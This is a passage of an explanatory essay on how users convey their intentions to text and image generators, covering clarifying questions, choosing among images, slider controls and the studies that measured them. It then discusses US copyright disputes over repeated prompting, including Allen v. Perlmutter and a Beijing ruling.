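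The calculation also assumes the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time will guess when it should ask. Users' answers can also be unclear. If the output still has a 10% chance of being wrong after the user answers, the total expected loss from asking is 3 units, and the threshold falls from 80% to 70%.

### Which question to ask

A poster has many details the system could ask about, and five questions at 2 units each already cost as much as one wrong output. The system therefore needs a way to choose. One approach is to ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Entropy measures this as the average number of bits that an answer will carry:

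H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of each possible answer.

Entropy alone would favour unpredictable but trivial details. The system in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* therefore multiplies it by a weight for how much the detail affects the result. For the poster, the scores might look like this:

| Question | Probabilities | Entropy | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
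| Drawn or photographed? | 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Which of four styles of lettering? | 25% each | 2 bits | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Should a strip stay blank? | 5% yes, 95% no | 0.29 bits | 1.0 | 0.29 |

The system would ask about the drawing style first and the blank strip last, because few posters need one. This order is sensible for most users but bad for this volunteer. As in Castro and colleagues' model, people with uncommon preferences get less help from a system built around common ones.

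An expected-loss rule like Horvitz's can give a different order. If a missing strip makes the poster useless, a loss of 100 units, then even a 5% chance of needing one is an expected loss of 5 units, which justifies asking a question that loses 2.

The probabilities come from a language model, which generates descriptions of several complete pictures that would fit everything the user has specified so far. If half of these pictures are drawings, the system treats a drawing as 50% likely. The probabilities reflect the model's estimate of what people usually want, and can be wrong for any particular person.

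### Answering with pictures

The system shows most of its questions as sets of pictures. Someone who asks for "an app icon for hiking" might see a mountain, a backpack, a pair of boots and a trail, and click the one they prefer. All the pictures use the same random seed and nearly the same prompt, so they differ mainly in the detail being asked about. Users can also choose "Other" and type an answer. The system keeps the answers in an editable list and turns it into a prompt.

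In the first test, a language model simulated the user. It received a target picture or a detailed prompt and answered the system's questions accordingly, up to 15 times. The table shows the average similarity to the target, measured by DreamSim, on 29 professional design tasks such as logos, posters and interiors.

| Method | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Original short prompt | 0.554 |
| Automatic rewriting without questions | 0.557 |
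| Questions chosen freely by a language model | 0.611 |
| Questions chosen by entropy and weight | 0.621 |

The automatic rewriter works like a blind-edit control, because its only information about the target was the original prompt. It produced almost no improvement, so the gains in the last two rows must come mostly from the answers. This is good evidence that the answers convey what users want to the model, at least with simulated users who always know what they want.

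Asking questions mattered much more than selecting them carefully. Freely chosen questions produced 85% of the total improvement, and the remaining difference is well within the margin of error. For posters, the freely chosen questions scored higher on one similarity measure and the calculated ones scored higher on another. Questions made little difference on a second set of 30 tasks that were more everyday, where all four methods scored between 0.633 and 0.654.

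The researchers then asked 128 people to create a picture of their own idea within 15 minutes. Half answered the system's questions and half wrote and revised prompts themselves. Those who answered questions rated alignment 19.8% higher on a questionnaire that mainly covered how well the system had helped them work out and express what they wanted. Both groups reported about the same workload. The researchers did not compare the final pictures with a record of the original idea.

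People who answered questions generated 4.9 images on average, compared with 8.1 for those who wrote prompts. But the 64 people in the question group also answered 676 questions, about 10.6 each, so they replaced about three rounds of looking at a picture and rewriting a prompt with ten or eleven clicks. That may well be worthwhile for someone who struggles to describe pictures. It saves less computing than generating three fewer images normally would, because the system also had to generate example pictures for each question.

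### Training a model to ask

A language model can also ask questions in an ordinary conversation. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) reported early evidence that models could sometimes learn people's preferences more accurately this way, and with less effort from users, than from prompts users write themselves.

However, the usual training methods give a model little reason to ask. They reward each reply by itself, and a complete draft looks more helpful than a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for what happens later in the conversation. During training, the model writes a possible reply, and a second model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward for the whole conversation is

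success at the task − penalty for length + rating of how engaging the conversation was

The training method simulates several continuations of each reply and averages their rewards.

The chatbot writing the book sale announcement could draft it immediately, assuming that the proceeds will go to the library, or first ask where the money will go. If it drafts immediately, the simulated conversations might end with an average success score of 0.6 and a length penalty of 0.4, because the user has to find and correct the mistaken assumption. If it asks first, the averages might be 0.8 and 0.3. Subtracting the penalty from the success score, and leaving out the engagement rating, gives 0.5 for the question and 0.2 for the draft, even though the question contains no part of the announcement.

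An unnecessary question lowers the reward because it makes the conversation longer without making it more successful. The model therefore learns when to ask without explicitly calculating the threshold. Wu, Galley and colleagues also tried simply instructing a model to ask questions, but it sometimes asked when it already had enough information.

Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and compared the trained version with one that was only instructed to ask questions. Both worked with simulated users who knew the goal.

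| Task | Instructed to ask | Trained on later turns |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, overlap in wording with a target article (0 to 100) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed its tests | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct answers to maths problems | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The improvements average 18.5% relative to the lower scores, but only two to four points in absolute terms. In a separate study, 201 people wrote documents with either a trained model or an ordinary one. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. The time saved is encouraging because an assistant that asks questions could easily have slowed people down.

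In training, the simulated user always has a goal, so the model learns to draw out an existing intent but not to help someone like the volunteer, who hasn't decided whether the poster should be funny or nostalgic and may adopt the first mood the model suggests.

### Choosing the next picture

Users can also guide a model by choosing among its outputs. Vafa and colleagues built a system for this after finding that people made little progress by rewriting prompts. The user writes one prompt and gets an image. The system then shows two variations, and the user picks one or keeps the current image. This happens four times, and the prompt never changes.

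To make a variation, the system mixes the random noise behind the current image with new noise:

new starting point = [(1 − s) × current noise + s × fresh noise] / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

The number s sets the step size. At 0.1, the new image stays close to the current one, while at 1, only the prompt carries over. The division keeps the overall amount of noise constant, as the image model requires.

If the steps are too small, the two variations look nearly the same and the system learns little from the user's choice, but steps that are too large discard what the user has already chosen. Vafa and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find good step sizes. A simulated user had a target image and always picked the option most similar to it. Over 60,000 practice sessions, the system tried ten step sizes in each of the four rounds and recorded how much closer the final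 image came to the target. It increasingly used the sizes that seemed best, while still testing those it was unsure about.

The system learned how far to step in each round, but nothing about what people like. Only the simulated user had access to the target.

The researchers then tested the method on 500 people with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old image model. Some targets came from ordinary image descriptions, and others were geometric tile patterns that are hard to describe. The table shows the average gain in DreamSim similarity from the first image to the last, with the share of sessions that improved in brackets.

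| Method | Ordinary images | Tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 (55%) | 0.029 (56%) |
| Choosing images, random variations | 0.040 (62%) | 0.053 (67%) |
| Choosing images, learned step sizes | 0.053 (74%) | 0.072 (71%) |

People improved more than twice as much with learned step sizes as they did by rewriting prompts. Random variations alone produced slightly over half of that advantage, and learning the step sizes added the rest.

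#### Why these choices carry information

In this system, each new pair of images starts from the image the user picked. If the volunteer chooses a poster with the cat curled up on the left, the next posters will probably have a similar cat in a similar place. The volunteer conveys a preference to the model without describing it, as in the earlier example where the volunteer only answered "keep" or "redo".

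Users convey little information by choosing among images. A choice among three images, including the current one, conveys at most 1.6 bits, so four rounds convey at most 6.3 bits. The earlier request for a grey cat conveyed 4.3 bits in two words. Choosing images is therefore most useful for things that are hard to name, such as the layout of a tile pattern.

The twofold advantage also includes some filtering. People who chose images saw nine, compared with five for those who rewrote prompts. They could also keep a good image, while a prompt writer's last image counted even if an earlier one was better. The benefit of learned step sizes doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from users conveying what they want, because larger steps give more varied images, which also help someone who is only filtering. A comparison group that picked from nine independently generated images would show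 how much the connection between rounds adds.

### Settings that stay in view

Some newer interfaces turn preferences scattered through earlier chat messages into settings that stay on the screen and apply to every new version.

*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns parts of a request for text into controls. If a user asks for "a funny blog post in 3 paragraphs", the system can turn "funny" into a slider and "3" into a number with buttons to raise or lower it. Toggles add or remove features such as a table, and dropdown menus offer alternatives, such as comparing two phones by camera instead of battery.

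The menus and numbers simply replace words in the prompt, but the sliders act on the model directly. At each step, the system calculates how likely every possible next token is with the word "funny" in the prompt and without it. The slider multiplies the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities by a number λ from 0 to 3:

log p(new) = log p(without) + λ × [log p(with) − log p(without)]

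Suppose a token has a 1% chance of coming next without the word "funny" and a 2% chance with it. The chance stays at 1% when λ = 0 and rises to 2% when λ = 1. When λ = 3, the token becomes eight times as likely as without the word, or about 8% before the system rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%.

A slider gives finer control than adjectives do. One participant using the ordinary chat wanted a text cut to half its length, got one cut to a fifth, and could only try to lengthen it again with more adverbs. In a technical test, an AI judge found that raising a slider by one step on a seven-step scale increased the strength of a quality such as formality by an average of 0.61 points (1 would be perfect control). Writing an instruction such as "formality: 2/7" in the prompt gave only 0.32 points per step.

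Users can also click on a setting to highlight the words it made more or less likely. If a sentence is unexpectedly silly, this could help them find out whether "funny" or "sarcastic" was responsible, which is hard to tell from an ordinary chat.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance*, present a similar idea for designing apps and websites. Their system sorts a request into fields at four levels: the product and its users, the overall visual style, the features of a screen, and individual components such as buttons. Users need to fill in only the fields they care about. The system can point out missing values and conflicts, such as a request for a design that is both "minimalist" and "information-dense".

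After generating a design, the system can analyse it and list the decisions the model made that the user had not specified. A user who asked for something "playful" might learn that the model rendered this as colour gradients, rounded corners and bold type. They can then keep or change each decision. For the poster, the list could include "books cover the bottom edge", which the volunteer might otherwise overlook.

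When the user changes a field, the system sends the model a prompt that identifies the changed value and includes the existing code to preserve. This addresses both lost corrections and damage to other parts, though the model still rewrites the whole component and may not preserve everything. Five of the 14 practitioners who tried the system said the ordinary chat had made unrelated changes. One had asked for a change at the top of the page and found different button colours at the bottom. Nine said the fields helped them keep edits local, but the researchers didn't count the unrequested changes under either system.

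### Feeling in control and getting closer

Both studies of persistent settings compared them with an ordinary chat that used the same underlying model. The first row of the table measures closeness to a known target, while the other rows are participants' own ratings.

| Measure | Chat | With settings |
|---|---|---|
| Text: target preferences met, out of 4 | 3.31 | 3.61 |
| Text: ability to get closer to the desired output, out of 7 | 3.58 | 6.42 |
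| Text: sense of control, out of 7 | 4.08 | 6.25 |
| App design: sense of control, out of 7 | 3.86 | 5.64 |
| App design: match with the user's goal, out of 7 | 4.86 | 5.64 |

In the text study, 12 people tried to reproduce emails and explanations with particular tones, formats and audiences. A rater who didn't know which system had produced each text checked whether it met four preferences. Participants met 83% of the preferences with the chat and 90% with the settings. But their ratings of how well they could get closer to the output they wanted were higher with the settings by almost half the length of the scale.

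The chat left little room for measured improvement, which explains part of the difference. A yes-or-no check also can't distinguish a text that is exactly as formal as the target from one that is only roughly so, and sliders are meant for that kind of fine adjustment. But the ratings could also reflect that people enjoy seeing and adjusting their preferences, whether or not the result gets much closer to what they want.

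In the app study, participants found the designs much easier to modify and the model's decisions much easier to understand, but the rating for matching their goal rose less than the other nine. Control has some value of its own, since a predictable interface is less frustrating. But feeling in control is weak evidence that users conveyed their goals to the model. People using the biased writing assistants also felt in control while their opinions shifted.

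### What the help costs

The simplest drawback of answering a system's questions is the time it takes. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Agarwal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to build two small websites, one a guide to planets and the other an encyclopedia of fantasy creatures. Participants used an ordinary chat for one site, and for the other they first answered questions about when people would use it, its tone, the main actions, what should stand out and what to avoid.

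With the questions, people typed an average of 24 fewer words in later revisions, but the whole task, including revisions, took 15.6 minutes longer. Ratings of how well the result reflected people's intentions differed by only 0.08 points between the two methods on a five-point scale. Eight of the 12 people still preferred the questions. Many said the questions made them think harder about what they wanted, although four complained that some were repetitive.

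With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate difference in quality, and participants spent some of the extra time waiting for the system to generate questions. But the ask-or-guess calculation makes a long questionnaire hard to justify here, because a wrong guess wastes little time when a website takes a minute to generate and correct. Several participants wanted to see a first version sooner.

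Participants in the study of visual questions found only about 53% of the questions useful on average. If a question takes 2 units and only about half are useful, each useful one takes nearly 4. In the earlier calculation, this lowers the threshold for asking from 80% to about 62%. Some participants wanted to skip questions or go back, which would reduce the burden of a poor one.

#### Questions that supply their own answers

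A less obvious problem is that a question can create the preference it asks about. One participant in that study began with a 21-word request for a large, light bedroom with a fireplace, a four-poster bed and big windows. After six rounds, the prompt had 160 words and included pastel murals, pop art and lighting under the bed.

The researchers describe this as discovering preferences, and they may be right. Another participant said that a question about lighting "made me realize I cared about that". But the person designing the bedroom chose from options the system had suggested, and nobody tested whether different options would have led to a different room. Picking pop art from five options shows that someone prefers it to the other four, but not that they already wanted it.

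The same uncertainty affects more open interfaces. In the text study, participants rated the settings much higher than the chat for discovering new preferences. All 12 liked a button that added suggested preferences to a short prompt, and one explained that it is easier to revise something than to create it. Such suggestions help undecided users, but they also determine which qualities those users think about.

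#### Options that leave things out

People may also stay within the options on the screen. In the study of visual questions, participants chose "Other" for only 31 of the 676 answers, and 46 of the 64 never used it. The options may have covered nearly everything they wanted, or some people may have accepted the nearest match because clicking a picture is easier than typing a description.

Some participants in the website study found the options inspiring, including ones they rejected. Others felt restricted, and one said that "the bounds for what the website would look like are framed by the questions".

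Options written by a language model will tend to be common, adding to the risk of fixation. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their fields may push designs towards conventional solutions when a brand needs something unusual. Four of their participants said that both the fields and the ordinary chat handled distinctive styles poorly. Some participants also found that long descriptions "thinned out" when the system sorted them into fields, so a structured interface can lose information the user has already provided.

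An open question doesn't suggest an answer, but users again have to find their own words for what they want. The website questionnaire combined open questions with multiple choice by putting a text box under each set of options. When asked what the poster should avoid, the volunteer might see "clutter", "dark colours" and "small print", and remember to type that nothing should cover the bottom strip.

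## The copyright dispute over repeated prompting

If another charity copies the finished poster for its own book sale, the volunteer's right to object under US copyright law depends on whether the volunteer is the poster's author.

US copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea. Anyone may draw a grey cat asleep on a stack of books, but copying a particular drawing of one usually requires permission. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that a work needs at least a minimal degree of creativity and that hard work cannot replace it. Writing hundreds of prompts therefore does not by itself give the user a copyright in the resulting picture. The prompts must make the user responsible for how the picture expresses its ideas.

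Long before image models existed, courts had to decide whether a person who gave instructions was an author of what someone else made from them. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort data. She was not an author because she had only described what the program should do. In *Andrien* (1991), a man gave a printing firm detailed directions for combining a series of maps. He could be the author of the result because the printer only had to transcribe what he had specified.

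When a person prompts a generative model, a machine carries out the instructions. A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. But Thaler had named an AI system as the author, so the ruling did not settle how far a human can get copyright in a work they generated with AI. *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes this as the remaining question.

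### The Copyright Office's view of revision

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) that, with current technology, prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to count as its authors. It regards prompts as instructions that convey ideas, while the system largely determines how the output expresses them.

The Office took the same view of repeated prompts. It treated revision as filtering, comparing it to "re-rolling" the dice because the user gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over the process. The Office said that however many times the user revises a prompt, the result reflects "the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation". Sookman (2025) quotes and disputes this passage in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*.

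According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the US Copyright Office accepts some randomness in an author's work and considers how much control the person had rather than how predictable the result was. But it rejects "authorship by adoption", the theory that people can become authors of an output by choosing it as the best match for their vision.

Others had told the Office that revision also conveys what the user wants. Schwabe's *Copyright Office Releases Second AI Report* mentions the argument that successive revisions bring the output closer to what the user has in mind. Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Office that people should count as authors if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception. The Authors Guild replied that unpredictable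 outputs make this hard to show, though it allowed for rare exceptions.

The Kernochan Center, a copyright research centre, worried instead about giving a prompt's writer rights in every picture the prompt can produce. Because one prompt can produce endless pictures, this would come close to granting copyright in a method of making pictures. That is a good reason not to let the volunteer claim every poster the final prompt could produce, but a weaker reason to reject a claim to the single poster the volunteer chose.

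### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen used Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" in 2022, and the image won a state art competition. He applied to register it with the U.S. Copyright Office that September without mentioning AI, but the Office learned from news coverage that he had used Midjourney. It refused his application and two requests to reconsider, and Allen sued in September 2024.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned a grid of four pictures each time. He chose one picture, used the "variations" feature to get four more like it, and selected one of those. He then retouched it in Photoshop and increased its resolution with other software.

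The Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own edits if he disclaimed the AI-generated material. He declined and sought copyright in the whole picture, so the dispute is mainly about what Midjourney produced.

Allen has never given the Office his prompts, and said that disclosing them could be like explaining a magic trick. He told the Office only what kinds of things they covered, such as subject, composition, tone, style and use of colour.

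In its January 2026 brief, the Office argues that these are ideas. It compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and looks at several attempts before accepting one. It also argues that the number of prompts weakens his case, because someone who could determine the expression wouldn't have to keep trying until an acceptable picture appeared.

The Office adds in a footnote that nothing in the record indicates that the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th. At each stage, it says, Allen could only accept the whole image or reject it and try again. In the same footnote, the Office says it is not considering newer models, released from early 2025, that let people edit images with instructions in plain English.

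#### Allen's conception

Allen answers the dice comparison by arguing that his prompts were deliberate steps towards a picture he had in mind, as The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* explains. He states in his motion that he "refined this idea over 600 times" and that the picture reflects his conception.

Allen also relies on the law of photography. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait because the photographer had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light. Allen argues that photographers also benefit from luck, and that artists may adopt accidents as their own. He cites *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), in which the court remarked that a copyist whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could keep the accidental result and copyright it.

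The Office answers that the copyist adopts an accident in their own work, whereas Allen wants to adopt one in Midjourney's. It also notes that he never claimed to have specified the number of people, the colours of the dresses or the placement of the lights. The missing prompts might have covered some of these details, but Allen is the one asking for registration, and he chose not to show them.

#### Selection and arrangement

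In *Prompting Progress* (2023), the law professor Edward Lee argues that the Office asks for too much. The Constitution lets Congress protect "Authors", and Lee finds nothing there that requires an author to control every detail, avoid randomness or predict the result. A minimum of creativity is enough. In *The Copyright Office's approach to AI is wrong. Here's why* (2023), he adds that a person can meet this test by selecting or arranging elements in the work. Lee also filed a brief supporting Allen.

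The Copyright Office does accept selection and arrangement as grounds for copyright in some cases. For *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book illustrated with Midjourney, it registered the text and the author's selection and arrangement of the text and pictures. It refused to register the individual pictures, despite the "hundreds or thousands" of prompts used to make them.

The disagreement is partly about what Allen selected. Lee's argument is fairly strong if Allen used prompts to choose the elements of the scene and how they fit together. It is weaker if he picked a finished picture from a grid, because he then took all its elements together rather than choosing each one. Allen concedes in his own motion that selecting a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

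Midjourney's region editor lets people mark part of a picture and redraw only that part with a changed prompt. The Copyright Office thinks such tools can give users control over the selection and placement of individual elements, so some of the results could qualify for copyright. In ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Office report on authorship AI* (2025), Lee welcomes this view but doubts that anyone can separate such editing from repeated prompting.

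In practice, though, a region editor leaves the rest of the picture in place, as in the example where the volunteer answers "keep" or "redo" for one detail at a time, while a fresh prompt can change any part of it. This difference is smaller with current conversational editors, because a written request can change one part of a picture and leave most of the rest alone.

Even if Lee is right, the resulting copyright may not cover much. In *Vibe Coding Authorship*, Lee discusses computer programs made with AI and accepts that copyright based on selection and arrangement protects only against nearly identical copies. Such a copyright in the poster would stop the other charity from reprinting it with a new date, but not from generating its own grey cat on a dark green background.

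### Could the first 623 prompts have mattered?

The Office's footnote may well be right about how Midjourney processed the last prompt. But even in a system that doesn't remember earlier attempts, those attempts can affect later pictures because the user learns from them. If the 300th picture was too dark, Allen could have added "bright light from behind" to the next prompt.

The comparison to rolling dice fits resampling the same prompt, but revising the prompt can change the odds. In Jahani and colleagues' experiment, prompts improved on average even though the system had no memory of earlier ones.

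However, the comparison is roughly right about how much people gain, because the improvements in that experiment and in Vafa and colleagues' study were small. Neither tested the 2022 version of Midjourney or anything close to 624 attempts, so we can't tell how much Allen gained by persisting.

The Office's examples don't settle this either. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced 12 green owl pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eyes. Three words leave nearly everything open, so we can't infer much from this variety about what a much longer prompt would determine. A better example is a detailed prompt for an elderly woman on a Star Trek spaceship. The picture showed a generic science-fiction setting and a woman who wasn't elderly, so adding details doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them.

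The claim that Allen could only accept or reject whole images is also hard to reconcile with the variations feature. When he chose a picture, Midjourney produced four more with a similar style and composition, so his choice influenced the next output. However, the brief describes only one such step.

#### What selection could have contributed

If Allen's prompts conveyed nothing to Midjourney and he only picked the best picture, he was choosing from 624 grids of four, or 2,496 pictures. That choice conveys at most 11.3 bits (log₂ 2,496), and choosing among the four variations adds at most two more. Together, the two choices could settle about 13 details, each with two equally likely options.

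A scene with several people in elaborate dresses has far more details than that, so selection alone can't have determined most of them. The details that selection didn't determine came from Allen's wording or from Midjourney, and nobody can work out how many came from each without the prompts.

If researchers had the prompts, they could run the first and the last on the same version of Midjourney, but they would also need a record of what Allen wanted before he began. The brief only has evidence of his intent from after the picture was made. Allen's attorney wrote that he accepted the picture because he was "aesthetically attracted to it" and because it was similar to what he had intended. A person could sincerely say the same even if their intent had changed along the way.

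### Conveying an intention without becoming an author

Proof that Allen's revisions conveyed his intent still might not win the case. The legal test concerns control over expression, and people can convey exactly what they want without having that control. The reverse is also possible, as the examples from the brief show:

| Person | Did the result follow an intention they conveyed? | Are they an author? |
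|---|---|---|
| The woman who described a program to programmers | Probably | No |
| The man who directed the printing of the maps | Yes | Possibly |
| The copyist whose hand slips at a clap of thunder | No | Yes, according to the court's remark |
| Someone who picks up a shell on a beach | No | No |

The volunteer could easily be in the same position as the woman in the first row. If the last prompt names all ten details of the poster and the model gets every one right, the volunteer has conveyed everything they cared about. But the Office could still treat "a grey cat asleep on old books" as an idea, because the model determined how the fur is drawn, where each shadow falls and how the books lean.

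The volunteer may not care about any of those choices, but they matter in copyright law because they are part of the expression. So a user can reasonably feel that the picture is exactly what they asked for, even though the Office maintains that the user didn't make it.

Sookman thinks the Office draws too sharp a line. He argues that copyright can protect an original combination of ideas and needn't cover every part of a work. Unpredictable outputs also don't prove that someone who keeps rejecting them can never have enough control. Rejecting outputs gives people considerable control over which picture they end up with, but little over how any particular picture turns out. The open question is whether the first kind of control counts.

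But the Office's position is partly factual. It says that revision doesn't change how much control the user has, and better models could make that false. The Office acknowledges that future systems might give users so much control that the machine's contribution becomes "rote or mechanical", like the printer's work on the maps.

### A different answer in Beijing

In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court recognised a user's copyright in a picture of a young woman made with Stable Diffusion. The user had chosen prompts and settings, then adjusted them after seeing the first result. The court counted these choices and adjustments as the user's own intellectual contribution. The Office, by contrast, treats the need to keep adjusting as a sign that the user lacks control. Neither approach requires measuring whether the later prompts worked better than the earlier ones.

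Lawyers disagree about how unusual the Beijing approach is. Lee thinks the bare-minimum test matches a general approach emerging in the EU, China and South Korea. Stech, in *Authors are Humans and Creativity is a Function of Humanness*, sees a growing consensus that a work must come from a human author's intellect and personality, and treats a Beijing Internet Court decision as an exception.

### What the Colorado court may leave open

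The law firm McBrayer expected the Colorado court to rule in the second or third quarter of 2026. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

The pending ruling may not settle whether repeated prompting can make someone an author. The Office argues that it had to refuse the application because Allen wouldn't disclaim the parts he hadn't authored. If the court finds that more than a trivial amount of the picture came from Midjourney, it could agree without deciding whether Allen's prompts made him the author of anything else in it. The court also has to rely on the evidence the Office had when it refused, so neither side can add the missing prompts or new experiments. If Allen wins, the Office says the court should send the application back for it to reconsider rather than order registration.

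Even after a ruling for the Office, copyright in a picture made today could also still be disputed. Someone who keeps the cat, changes the background and then clears the bottom strip through written edits is using the kind of system that the Office's footnote excludes from the case.
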